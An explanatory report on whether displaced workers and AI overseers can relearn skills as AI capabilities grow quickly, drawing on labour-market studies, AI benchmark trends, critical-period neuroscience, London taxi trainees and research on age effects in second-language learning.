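# Limits on adult relearning and human relevance after rapid AI-driven change

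## Who has to relearn, and how fast the work is changing

Relearning means learning new skills as an adult after existing ones have lost their use. Earlier technologies forced typesetters and telephone operators to relearn, but such changes usually affected one trade at a time and took decades. AI systems now do parts of many office jobs at once, and they keep improving while people are still learning to work with them or looking for other work.

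The two groups who have to relearn are displaced workers and overseers. Displaced workers have lost their jobs because the work itself went away, not because of their conduct, and they have to learn different work. Overseers are responsible for checking what an AI system does and for correcting or stopping it. They have to keep understanding work that a machine now does and may do differently a few months later.

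A 50-year-old customer service clerk might have answered billing queries for an insurer for twenty years before the insurer hands them to an AI system. A 40-year-old software engineer who used to write code might now mostly read it, deciding what to accept from an AI agent (a program that carries out a many-step task on its own). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gives software engineering and customer service as examples of highly exposed professions.

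AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure alone does not determine whether workers gain or lose, since a clerk who loses a job and an engineer whose job changes can both have high scores. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore also score adaptive capacity, which reflects how well placed people are to change jobs rather than how well they learn. The two scores tend to rise together across the paper's 300 occupations, which cover 91.9% of the US workforce. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million also have above-median adaptive capacity. Another 3.3 million workers combine high exposure with low adaptive capacity, mostly in clerical, administrative support and assistance roles.

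### Four separate limits

The question of whether adults can relearn has four parts. The first is whether a person can reach the required standard at all, given enough practice. The second is how long that takes. The third is whether the extra earnings cover the fees and the wages lost during study. The fourth is whether employers still need the skill by the time the person has learned it.

Suppose the clerk signs up for a bookkeeping course. Someone who has handled billing for twenty years should find little of it too hard, and a year of classes might cover it, so capacity and time look fine. The payoff is more doubtful, because the clerk has perhaps fifteen working years left and would start again at the bottom of a trade. Demand may not last, since bookkeeping is the kind of office work that AI systems can do. Demand for nurses looks steadier, but the training takes years, and the clerk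 may run out of savings before finishing it.

The engineer's position is almost the reverse, because a working programmer can already read code, still earns a salary, and has an employer who wants reviewers now. The problem is time. An engineer learns by experience where a particular model tends to go wrong, and that knowledge loses value when the next model makes different mistakes. Capacity could also become a problem later, if agents produce work that no reviewer can follow. A reviewer who has stopped writing code also risks deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

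Arguments about relearning often go wrong by treating evidence about one limit as evidence about another. If older trainees learn more slowly, that affects how long retraining takes and how much it pays off, but it doesn't show whether they eventually learn the material. Similarly, students may learn everything a retraining programme teaches even if it fails to raise their earnings.

### Why language and reading come into it

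The case for a hard limit on adults' capacity to relearn comes mainly from the study of development. A critical period is a stretch of development in which a brain circuit needs certain experience, after which that experience has far less effect. Learning is easiest during a sensitive period but remains possible later. Both terms describe changes in plasticity, the ability of brain circuits to change with experience. If a job depended on a circuit whose critical period had closed, no course could fully make up for the missed experience.

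Researchers have studied the effect of age on language and literacy longer than on any other adult skills, so this report uses them as evidence. The research also distinguishes the speed of learning from ultimate attainment, the level a learner finally reaches, while job-training statistics tend to combine the two. Someone who learns slowly can still reach a high level, and someone who starts quickly can level off early. Speed corresponds to the time limit and ultimate attainment to capacity.

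The analogy has a serious weakness, because most occupational skills are neither perceptual nor grammatical. Someone learning bookkeeping studies rules and routines, mostly stated outright, in a language they already know. They do not have to hear an unfamiliar contrast between two consonants or pick up a grammatical gender system without thinking about it. A steep effect of age on accent is therefore poor evidence about bookkeeping, and the comparison probably overstates the biological limit. It is more useful for estimating how many hours of practice fluent performance takes. The language evidence does apply directly to displaced workers who read poorly or do not know the language of the country they work in, since they may need these skills before they can start on any others.

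### How fast AI systems are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a quantity called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

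p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half. Task length is measured in the hours a person would need, as a scale of difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

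In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). In January, METR (2026) had estimated 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023, so doubling appears to have sped up, though the tasks changed between the estimates.

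Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and showed that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

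These time horizons don't translate directly to jobs. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who don't know the project's history; an engineer with years in the same codebase would be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with success criteria that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people. The models' judgment lags too. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google report for real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Given that gap, a 27-hour horizon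 does not mean that AI can do three days of anyone's job.

A second measure is based on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields ranging from game development to architecture. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI version is at least as good as the professional's.

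In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released thirteen months later, in November 2026, scored 41.3%, about sixteen times as high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the source for that score, also lists 17.9% for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 41% success rate is a percentage of projects, not of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Those exclusions cover most of what the clerk did and much of what the engineer reviews. A firm using an agent with that success rate also still needs someone who can tell which projects succeeded.

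### Training time against that pace

Adult training is slow compared with AI progress. The table lists typical training lengths, and its last column shows how much METR's time horizon would grow over each one if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Training | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | 6 months | 1.7 | about 3 times |
| Two-year course | 24 months | 6.7 | about 100 times |
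| Apprenticeship in a skilled trade | 48 months | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |

This is arithmetic and should not be read as a forecast. Starting from 27 hours, the apprenticeship row leads to tasks that would take one person 135 years of full-time work, a length at which the measure no longer means much. The recent past is safer evidence of how much can change during a course. A student who began a two-year course in October 2025, when the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty, is now a little over halfway through, and the best agent completes two in five. Anyone who chose that course had to guess what employers would want by the end of it, with very little evidence.

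Longer training can still be the better choice, because how exposed the new work is to AI matters at least as much as how long it takes to learn. An apprentice electrician spends four years learning physical work that neither measure covers, while a six-month certificate in routine data analysis prepares someone for work in an area where AI is improving fastest. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and cautioned that it may not extend to other tasks.

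### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet produced mass displacement in the United States. The clearest signs of an effect are in hiring, especially of the young.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of payrolls, and that new unemployment claims in early November averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). The 3% is rough because people cannot always tell why they lost a job, but the true figure would have to be much higher to indicate a wave of layoffs.

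In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to follow millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread, economy-wide displacement. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was largest in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for human tasks. The pattern remains when technology firms are excluded. But it weakens when the analysis accounts for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so the economists call their results descriptive rather than causal.

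White-collar work as a whole looks similar. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends would predict. The report's researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, but say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which years set the trend.

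Evidence on new graduates appears to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed college majors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. These findings can both be right, because Fairlie and Wu's headline rate covers all recent graduates, which dilutes a loss among the most exposed, and a graduate who takes a job in a lower-paying sector does not count as unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates taking such jobs.

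Goldman Sachs economists, whom Lichtenberg quotes, expect AI displacement to have a larger impact after 2027, and one of them estimates that it could eventually reach up to 9% of workers. They base this on earlier automation, when the share of Americans in routine jobs fell during recessions and did not recover. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence about the next downturn. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a milder change, in which checking and supervision take up more of each job as the core tasks shrink. If he is right, many more workers will end up in the engineer's position than in the clerk's.

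Slow hiring is a problem for displaced workers even while layoffs stay rare, because anyone who retrains has to get hired again, often at entry level. The clerk with a new bookkeeping certificate would compete for the same openings as a 23-year-old. It is hard to tell from the payroll study whether employers treat the two alike, because the study sorts workers by age rather than by time in the occupation.

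## How critical periods close and which skills they limit

The best evidence that experience can come too late concerns vision. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched shut one eye of young kittens and left the other open. Wiesel (1981) reported in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that kittens that spent their first three months this way were blind in the closed eye after it was reopened. Most cells in their primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, responded only to the other eye. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that over 98% of recorded neurons no longer responded to the deprived eye.

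Hubel and Wiesel traced the blindness to a change in the cortex. They found no damage to the eye that could explain it, and the relay cells between eye and cortex had shrunk but still responded briskly to light. In a normal monkey, signals from the two eyes arrive in the cortex in alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. When one eye is closed early in life, the open eye's bands spread over much of the space that the closed eye's bands would have occupied.

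The effect depends on age. The table shows what Wiesel reported for four monkeys.

| Age when one eye closed | Length of closure | Shift of cortical cells to the open eye |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Nearly complete |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate |
| 6 years (adult) | 18 months | None obvious |

In the first six weeks of a monkey's life, closing one eye for a few days substantially shifted the visual cortex's responses toward the open eye. In the second year, the closure had to last months to cause a shift, and by about age two it no longer had this effect. Wiesel put the critical period at three to four months in cats and, from clinical observations, at up to five to ten years in people, with most of the susceptibility in the first year. Consistent with this, adults who have had cataracts for years usually see normally after surgery, while children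 born with cataracts often have permanent deficits.

Wiesel also described a test of recovery. The experimenters opened the closed eye and closed the other one, so that the monkey had to rely on the eye it had never used. When they did this at three or six weeks, nearly all the cells switched to the newly opened eye. At one year, almost none did, even though the monkey then used only that eye for two and a half years.

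Adult visual cortex still changes a little. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a critique of claims about large-scale rewiring, describes the adult cat's response to eye closure as much weaker than the kitten's, but treats this as a difference of degree. *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically* reports that when young adult humans wear a translucent patch over one eye for two and a half hours, that eye gains influence over what they see. This effect is temporary, whereas the kittens' loss was permanent.

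### What opens and closes the period

The usual explanation is that a critical period opens when inhibitory cells, which damp the activity of their neighbours, mature about a week after a kitten or mouse opens its eyes. Before then, the cells are too immature for experience to have lasting effects. Evidence from experiments supports this explanation. Diazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition, makes the period start earlier. And when researchers transplanted immature inhibitory cells into the visual cortex of adult mice, a new period of plasticity began about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells had reached the age at which an animal's own cells would normally start the first one.

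Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute that the period opens at all. They cite recordings in which excitation and inhibition are already in balance when the eyes open. They argue that the first week appears inactive because of how researchers measured plasticity. Closing the dominant eye that week also holds back the weaker eye's connections, so the ratio between the two eyes barely changes even though vision is already altering the circuit. They think maturing inhibition makes changes last rather than starting them. The transplanted cells could instead have restored plasticity because a loss of vision would briefly weaken the inhibition those cells supply, leaving neighbouring cells free to rewire.

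The closing matters more for adult learners, and several molecular brakes seem to work together to cause it. One is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around inhibitory cells as they mature. The protein Otx2 enters these cells and controls when the nets form. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* (2025) explains that blocking its entry keeps the nets immature and the visual cortex plastic. Another brake involves myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, which carries signals that limit rewiring. Nerve cells detect those signals partly through the Nogo receptor, and deleting this receptor from a single layer of visual cortex is enough to keep plasticity at juvenile levels in adulthood. Experience also removes NMDA receptors from the synapses that carry signals into the cortex from the thalamus,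 the brain's sensory relay. These synapses need the receptors to change strength.

Removing a brake restores plasticity, which suggests that adult circuits are held in place rather than worn out. This stability makes sense because every later stage of vision depends on cells in primary visual cortex that detect edges, orientations and depth. If those cells kept changing what they responded to, everything built on them would have to change too. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that fixing only the incoming synapses solves this problem, because it stabilises basic perception while connections elsewhere in the cortex stay plastic for lifelong learning. Fixing those synapses also makes a poor start permanent, as it did for the kittens.

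Lower plasticity may also protect memory. In a blog post on the idea of a plasticity therapy, Benjamin describes the theory that new learning can overwrite old, so a brain that learned everything quickly would also forget quickly. Artificial neural networks do lose the ability to perform an earlier task when engineers train them only on a new one. Benjamin doubts that this comparison shows much, because the brain may be nowhere near its capacity and plasticity may decline for other reasons. If the theory is right, though, a drug that made a 50-year-old learn like an infant could also make that person forget some of what they already knew.

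### Attempts to restore plasticity in adults

The best-known attempt to reopen a critical period in people tested absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing a reference note. Most people who have it began music lessons before the age of six. Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013), in *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, gave 24 men aged 18 to 27 either a placebo or valproate, an epilepsy drug that blocks an enzyme thought to limit plasticity. The men took capsules for two weeks, and in the second week they watched a training video for about ten minutes a day that paired six notes with six first names, such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano tones and chose a name for each.

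The valproate group averaged 5.09 correct answers and the placebo group 3.50, compared with 3 expected from guessing. The groups then swapped treatments and learned six new notes. The valproate group averaged 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33, neither distinguishable from guessing. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is plausible, but the whole result then rests on 23 men tested once, with no measure of their ability beforehand. The blinding was also weak, since 17 of the 18 men who finished both rounds correctly guessed when they had taken the drug, mostly from side effects such as drowsiness and nausea. Gervain and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and asked for replications.

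Even taken at face value, the gain was small. A score of 5.09 out of 18 is 28%, while people with absolute pitch usually get 70% to 99% right. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (2019) makes the same point about the drug study and reports that intensive training without a drug can produce the ability in some adults. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, also reported adults learning to judge pitch quickly and accurately. If adults can learn absolute pitch through training alone, its critical period never closed in the way that the one for the monkeys' vision did, so absolute pitch is a poor test of whether a drug reopens a critical period.

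Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, used a test in which a mouse spends time with other mice on one kind of bedding and time alone on another, then chooses between the two. Adolescent mice learn to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults normally do not. Adult males did learn the preference two days after a single dose of psilocybin (15 mice), LSD (9), ketamine (18) or ibogaine (12). The two groups given salt water (17 and 14 mice) did not.

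The effect was gone within a week of ketamine, but it lasted two weeks after psilocybin, three after LSD and at least four after ibogaine. Nardou and colleagues noted that this order matches how long each drug's subjective effects last in people.

Later experiments raise doubts about whether the drugs reopened a critical period. Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues had earlier replicated the finding that only adolescent mice learn the social preference. *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* (2025) reports their results with longer conditioning, which alternated 24-hour sessions over six days and used siblings as companions. Adults learned well without any drug, and 71% of them showed a stronger preference than the average for all the mice, compared with 39% of those in mid-adolescence. They did not test psychedelics, so their result does not contradict Nardou's drug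 effect. But it suggests that adult mice had never lost the ability, and that the drugs may have made up for a brief or unrewarding procedure.

Attempts to find lasting effects of psilocybin on other mouse behaviour have mostly failed. For *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior* (Lu, White and colleagues, 2025), five laboratories ran the same experiments at nearly seven times Nardou's dose. They used about 200 mice and found no effects once the drug had worn off, as The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* reports. The review *Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics* (2026) lists social preference among the behaviours that showed no reliable change a day later, and *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice* (2026) found no effect on social preference after a day or a week. These are not failed replications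 of Nardou's experiment, because liking company is different from learning to associate a place with it, but they do make a general reopening of social learning less likely.

Nobody knows whether humans have the same critical period, a question raised in The Transmitter by Clinton Canal, a pharmaceutical scientist who was not involved in Nardou's study. Researchers have still registered a trial, described in Veeva's *Psychedelic healing adjunct therapy harnessing opened malleability*, that would combine a psychedelic with rehabilitation after a stroke.

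Vision research has a clearer medical target in amblyopia, poor sight in one eye caused by abnormal input in early childhood. Doctors usually treat it by covering the stronger eye, but this works less well as children get older. *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus* (2026) reports an alternative tested in cats. Researchers temporarily silenced one retina with a drug, which reduced a structural protein in the relay cells serving that eye. The effect was smaller in older animals but still occurred in animals well past the classical critical period. The finding could eventually help adults whose amblyopia went untreated, but it would not help a clerk with healthy eyes retrain.

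### London's taxi trainees

Ordinary training can change an adult brain substantially without any drug. To qualify as a London taxi driver, a trainee has to learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest. Trainees call this "the Knowledge", and it usually takes three to four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) tested and scanned 79 male trainees at the start of training and 31 men who were not training, then tested both groups again three to four years later.

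Of the 79 trainees, 41 qualified. Thirty-nine of these came back for the second round, as did 20 who had failed or given up. At the outset, those who qualified were about 38 on average, and the others about 40. At the first round, the trainees who would later qualify did not differ from the others in IQ, memory or brain structure. By the second, every trainee who had qualified had gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Neither the unsuccessful trainees nor the comparison group showed any change.

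This design is much stronger than a comparison of taxi drivers with other people, which cannot rule out that people with a large hippocampus are more likely to become taxi drivers. But all the participants were men, and nobody assigned them to train or not. Brain scans measure volume, so they cannot show whether the increase came from new neurons, new connections or supporting cells. Woollett and Maguire also acknowledge that those who qualified may have had a genetic capacity for this kind of change that the others lacked.

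The learning came with weaker memory on some other tasks. Newly qualified drivers did worse than the comparison group when asked to redraw a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. Earlier studies found similar weaknesses in working drivers, who were slower to learn where objects stood on a table (*The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*) and remembered fewer word pairs (*Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*). The pattern seems to reverse in retired drivers, which suggests that the weaknesses last only as long as the skill is in use, and that the brain changes fade when drivers stop needing the map.

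Trainees who qualified studied for an average of about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours, which is about three years of full-time work. Those who did not qualify trained for a similar number of months but studied only about 17 hours a week. The adults who succeeded could therefore learn an unusually demanding body of knowledge in mid-life, but few displaced workers could study that much without an income.

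### Which parts of a job resemble a closed circuit

The case for a biological limit on relearning relies on an inference from lost plasticity in adult sensory cortex to a lost capacity to learn new work. The taxi trainees are a direct counterexample. A displaced clerk's situation also differs from that of the kittens, which lacked ordinary sight while their visual cortex was forming. The clerk saw and heard normally as a child and lacks only instruction in a trade, which childhood brain development does not depend on.

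Some job skills come close to the sensory case, most clearly telling speech sounds apart. Gorzek and Trachtenberg write that people who never hear certain speech sounds during the critical period permanently lose the ability to distinguish them, although they can go on learning languages into adulthood. A clerk who moved into telephone work in a second language might therefore mishear a customer's name, however well they knew the product. Adults also have difficulty with grammar, but this is weaker evidence that a critical period has closed.

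Rapid visual recognition is harder to classify. A baggage screener looking for a knife on an X-ray and a fluent reader taking in a word both rely on fast processing that they could not explain step by step, much like the work of a sensory circuit. But normally sighted adults already have the edge and shape detectors this skill uses, so they only have to learn which combinations matter. The obstacle is therefore probably the amount of practice needed to become fast, rather than a closed critical period. The most serious reason to doubt this is that people who learn to read as adults read slowly.

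Learning facts, rules and procedures depends on memory and reasoning, not on circuits that close after a critical period. Examples include tax codes, drug doses, the order of steps in a safety check and the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase, with the Knowledge as an extreme case. Most jobs combine this kind of learning with some perception. A trainee nurse has to memorise doses and procedures, and also to recognise an abnormal breathing sound through a stethoscope. If a 50-year-old trainee had difficulty hearing the sound, that would be a reason to suspect a perceptual limit, whereas difficulty with the doses would suggest a problem with study time, teaching or ordinary age-related changes in memory.

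### How much is due to learning conditions

The psychologist Rachel Wu and colleagues argue that adults learn less than children partly because they learn under worse conditions. A six-year-old spends most of the day being taught, in small steps, by people who expect mistakes. An adult may have two evenings a week after work and feel embarrassed to ask a basic question. If Wu is right, more time and better teaching would remove some of the difference that people attribute to age. In small trials by Wu's group, older adults took classes in several new skills at once, and their scores on cognitive tests improved. The trials show that older people can benefit from demanding study, but measuring how much of the gap between adults and children comes from conditions would require giving both groups the same teaching and hours.

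The vision experiments limit this argument. After experimenters switched which eye the monkey could use at one year old, it relied entirely on the previously neglected eye for two and a half years, yet almost no cells switched to that eye. Better conditions could hardly have helped. Misiołek's adult mice, by contrast, learned something that earlier tests suggested they could not, once they had longer conditioning with siblings as companions. An apparent critical period can therefore reflect either a real closure or the way researchers taught the animals, and researchers cannot tell which by testing under only one set of conditions.

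The taxi trainees fit Wu's account fairly well. Those who gave up mostly blamed the time commitment, money or family obligations, and very few said the streets were too hard to remember. Woollett and Maguire suspect that some of them had trouble with memory but gave other reasons. Trainees who were learning slowly may also have become discouraged and studied less, which could explain the difference in study hours. More time and money would probably have helped some trainees to qualify, but the study cannot show how many.

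## Learning a second language as an adult

People who start a second language in childhood usually end up with better grammar and a lighter accent than people who start as adults. If age sets a hard limit on any skill that people use at work every day, the limit should show up in second-language learning. Many adults study languages in evening classes, so there is unusually good evidence on whether partial success is worthwhile.

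### Separating age from practice

The effect of starting age is hard to isolate because a learner's current age equals their starting age plus their years of practice. If one 50-year-old began English at 20 and another began at 40, the second started later but has also had twenty fewer years of practice. A researcher cannot tell from their test scores alone which of these matters.

Researchers usually test only people with long experience of the language, which measures ultimate attainment. But Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker point out in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018) that this does not show when the ability to learn declines. Suppose that this ability stayed constant until age 15 and then collapsed, and that mastering a language took ten years. Someone who started at 5 would finish just in time, but someone who started at 8 would have only seven years before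 the collapse, and someone who started at 12 only three. Ultimate attainment would fall as starting age rose above 5, even though the ability to learn did not change until 15.

In the first months of learning a second language, adults do better than children, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and draw on their first language. Children's advantage appears only over years, so early progress is a misleading guide to long-term results.

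Most earlier studies were also too small, with 50 to 250 participants. Hartshorne and colleagues simulated studies the size of a classic one from 1989, which had 69 participants, and found that random variation alone could place the end of the best starting period at almost any age. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (Vanhove, 2013) reanalysed two datasets that had seemed to support a critical period and found that the predicted age pattern did not hold consistently across languages.

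### The estimate of 17.4 years

Hartshorne and colleagues put a ten-minute English grammar quiz online to reach enough people. An algorithm used each person's answers to guess their native language and dialect, and people shared the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook. Participants judged whether some sentences were grammatical and chose the pictures that matched others. The final sample contained 669,498 people, and 95 questions counted towards their scores.

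The analysis compared three groups. Monolinguals grew up speaking only English. Immersion learners either learned English alongside another language from birth or had spent at least 90% of their time since first exposure in an English-speaking country. Non-immersion learners had spent no more than a year in an English-speaking country.

The model treats grammar as a fixed amount of material, which a learner absorbs quickly at first and then more slowly as less remains to learn:

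g(t) = 1 − exp(−E ∫ r(s) ds), with the integral running from a to t

Here *g* is the share of the grammar that a person knows at age *t*, *a* is the age at which they first encountered English, and *r(s)* is their learning rate at age *s*. *E* adjusts for how much English a group of learners gets compared with monolinguals. The learning rate stays at a constant level *r₀* until a critical age *c*, and then falls along a curve:

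r(s) = r₀ × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − c − δ))))

The value of *α* sets how steep the fall is, and *δ* shifts it earlier or later.

As a hypothetical example, if *E* × *r₀* were 0.15 a year, a learner would know 78% of the grammar after ten years, 95% after twenty and 99% after thirty. At half that rate, the learner would know only 89% after thirty years.

The model can separate age from practice because people with equal practice practised at different ages. If learning slows at 17.4, someone with ten years' experience who started at 10 had more than seven years at the full rate, while someone with the same experience who started at 20 had none. Hartshorne and colleagues searched for the single curve of learning rate by age that best reproduced the average scores of all three groups. In the best fit, the decline began at age 17.4, and the curve accounted for 89% of the variation in those averages.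 A constant learning rate accounted for 66%, and a single drop with no further decline accounted for 70%.

People who want to reach the level of someone bilingual from birth have to start well before age 17.4. Among learners with at least thirty years' experience, those who started by age 10 to 12 reached about that level, and those who started later did steadily worse. Hartshorne and colleagues attribute this to how long grammar takes to learn. Even native speakers kept improving until about 30, so someone who starts at 15 has too few years of learning at the full rate before 17.4. Late starters still learned a great deal. Immersion learners who began in their late twenties eventually outscored the youngest native speakers in the sample, who were about seven.

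The estimate depends on several assumptions. Each person took the quiz once, so the learning curves combine results from people of different ages instead of following anyone over time. The model also assumes that the same rate curve applies to everyone, whatever their first language. Most importantly, it uses a single value of *E* for each group. If people practise English less after they leave school, that change can only appear in the model as a fall in their ability to learn.

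### What later analyses changed

Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2022) argued in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* that the single sharp age of decline was an artefact. They fitted two versions of the model to each kind of learner separately: the original, in which learning ability has a breaking point, and one in which it declines continuously. The continuous version fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and early immersion learners. Only non-immersion learners and later immersion learners showed a breaking point.

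A year earlier, Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, had repeated the original analysis with 1,131,401 people. They replaced the simple score with one that accounts for each question's difficulty and added a more flexible curve that could fit gradual declines as well as sudden ones. They defined the critical age as the age at which the learning rate had fallen by 5%. Their four combinations of score and curve gave nearly the same critical age, with 95% confidence intervals that together ran from 17.0 to 19.4 years.

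| Analysis | Learners | When learning slows |
|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and colleagues | All groups together | From 17.4 years |
| Van der Slik and colleagues | Monolinguals, bilinguals, early immersion learners | Continuously, with no sharp age |
| Van der Slik and colleagues | Non-immersion learners | From 18.6 years |
| Van der Slik and colleagues | Later immersion learners | From 19.0 years |
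| Chen and Hartshorne | All groups together | From 17.9 to 18.3 years |

The larger analysis makes it unlikely that the original result came from chance, crude scoring or a formula that favours sudden drops. It does not settle the dispute about separate groups, because it still estimates one age for everyone. It is also not an independent replication, because it used the same quiz and more than half of its participants were in the original sample. Hartshorne later wrote a rebuttal arguing that the data show no difference in how age affects different groups of bilinguals, but as of September, Hartshorne's CV (2024) still listed it as submitted.

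All three analyses agree that adults learn grammar more slowly than children, and none finds a sudden drop at puberty. They disagree about whether ability holds steady until the late teens or declines gradually from an earlier age. According to Mayberry's *Rethinking the critical period for language*, researchers agree that starting later in childhood lowers ultimate attainment in both signed and spoken languages, and disagree mainly about the slope of the decline.

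For a 50-year-old clerk, the dispute matters less than the shape of the curve in middle age, but these models reveal little about it. Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik (2023), in *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, note that the learning rate eventually reaches zero in all the fitted models. This is partly because the formula forces any decline to continue towards zero. Chen and Hartshorne considered a version that could level off above zero, but dropped it when it did slightly worse on artificial test curves. Evidence from adults who take courses and exams is a better guide to what people can learn at 40 or 50.

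### Schooling, practice and the first language

Seventeen or eighteen is also when many people leave school. Van der Slik and colleagues interpret the breaking points in their analysis as effects of schooling. That makes sense for non-immersion learners, many of whom first learned English in class and may have practised less once lessons ended. Hartshorne and colleagues accept that such a social change could explain the result, but add that societies may have chosen this age for leaving school because learning changes then. They suggest comparing people on different educational tracks. If the decline began earlier among people who left school at 16 than among those who stayed until 22, schooling would be the more likely cause.

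The amount and quality of practice could explain a more gradual decline. Flege (2018) argues in *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* that people who immigrate as adults may do worse than people who immigrate as children because they hear less of the new language and hear it from less fluent speakers. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition “Defective”?* estimates that a native speaker has heard about 87,600 hours of their language by age 30, while the classroom learners it tested had received an average of 2,220 hours of instruction.

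In Chen and Hartshorne's data, people who started English later were less likely to call it one of their main languages. The likelihood fell smoothly up to a starting age of at least 30, with no break in the late teens. Flege's explanation therefore fits the continuous decline that van der Slik and colleagues found in some groups better than it fits a sharp drop. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find a language hard may avoid using it.

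A well-learned first language can interfere with a second. If interference built up gradually through childhood, the ability to learn grammar should start falling early, which conflicts with a plateau lasting until age 17. Interference could still explain a plateau if it grew suddenly after some threshold. Hartshorne and colleagues consider puberty a less likely explanation, because girls reach puberty earlier than boys but their learning did not slow down earlier. They do not rule out brain changes in late adolescence.

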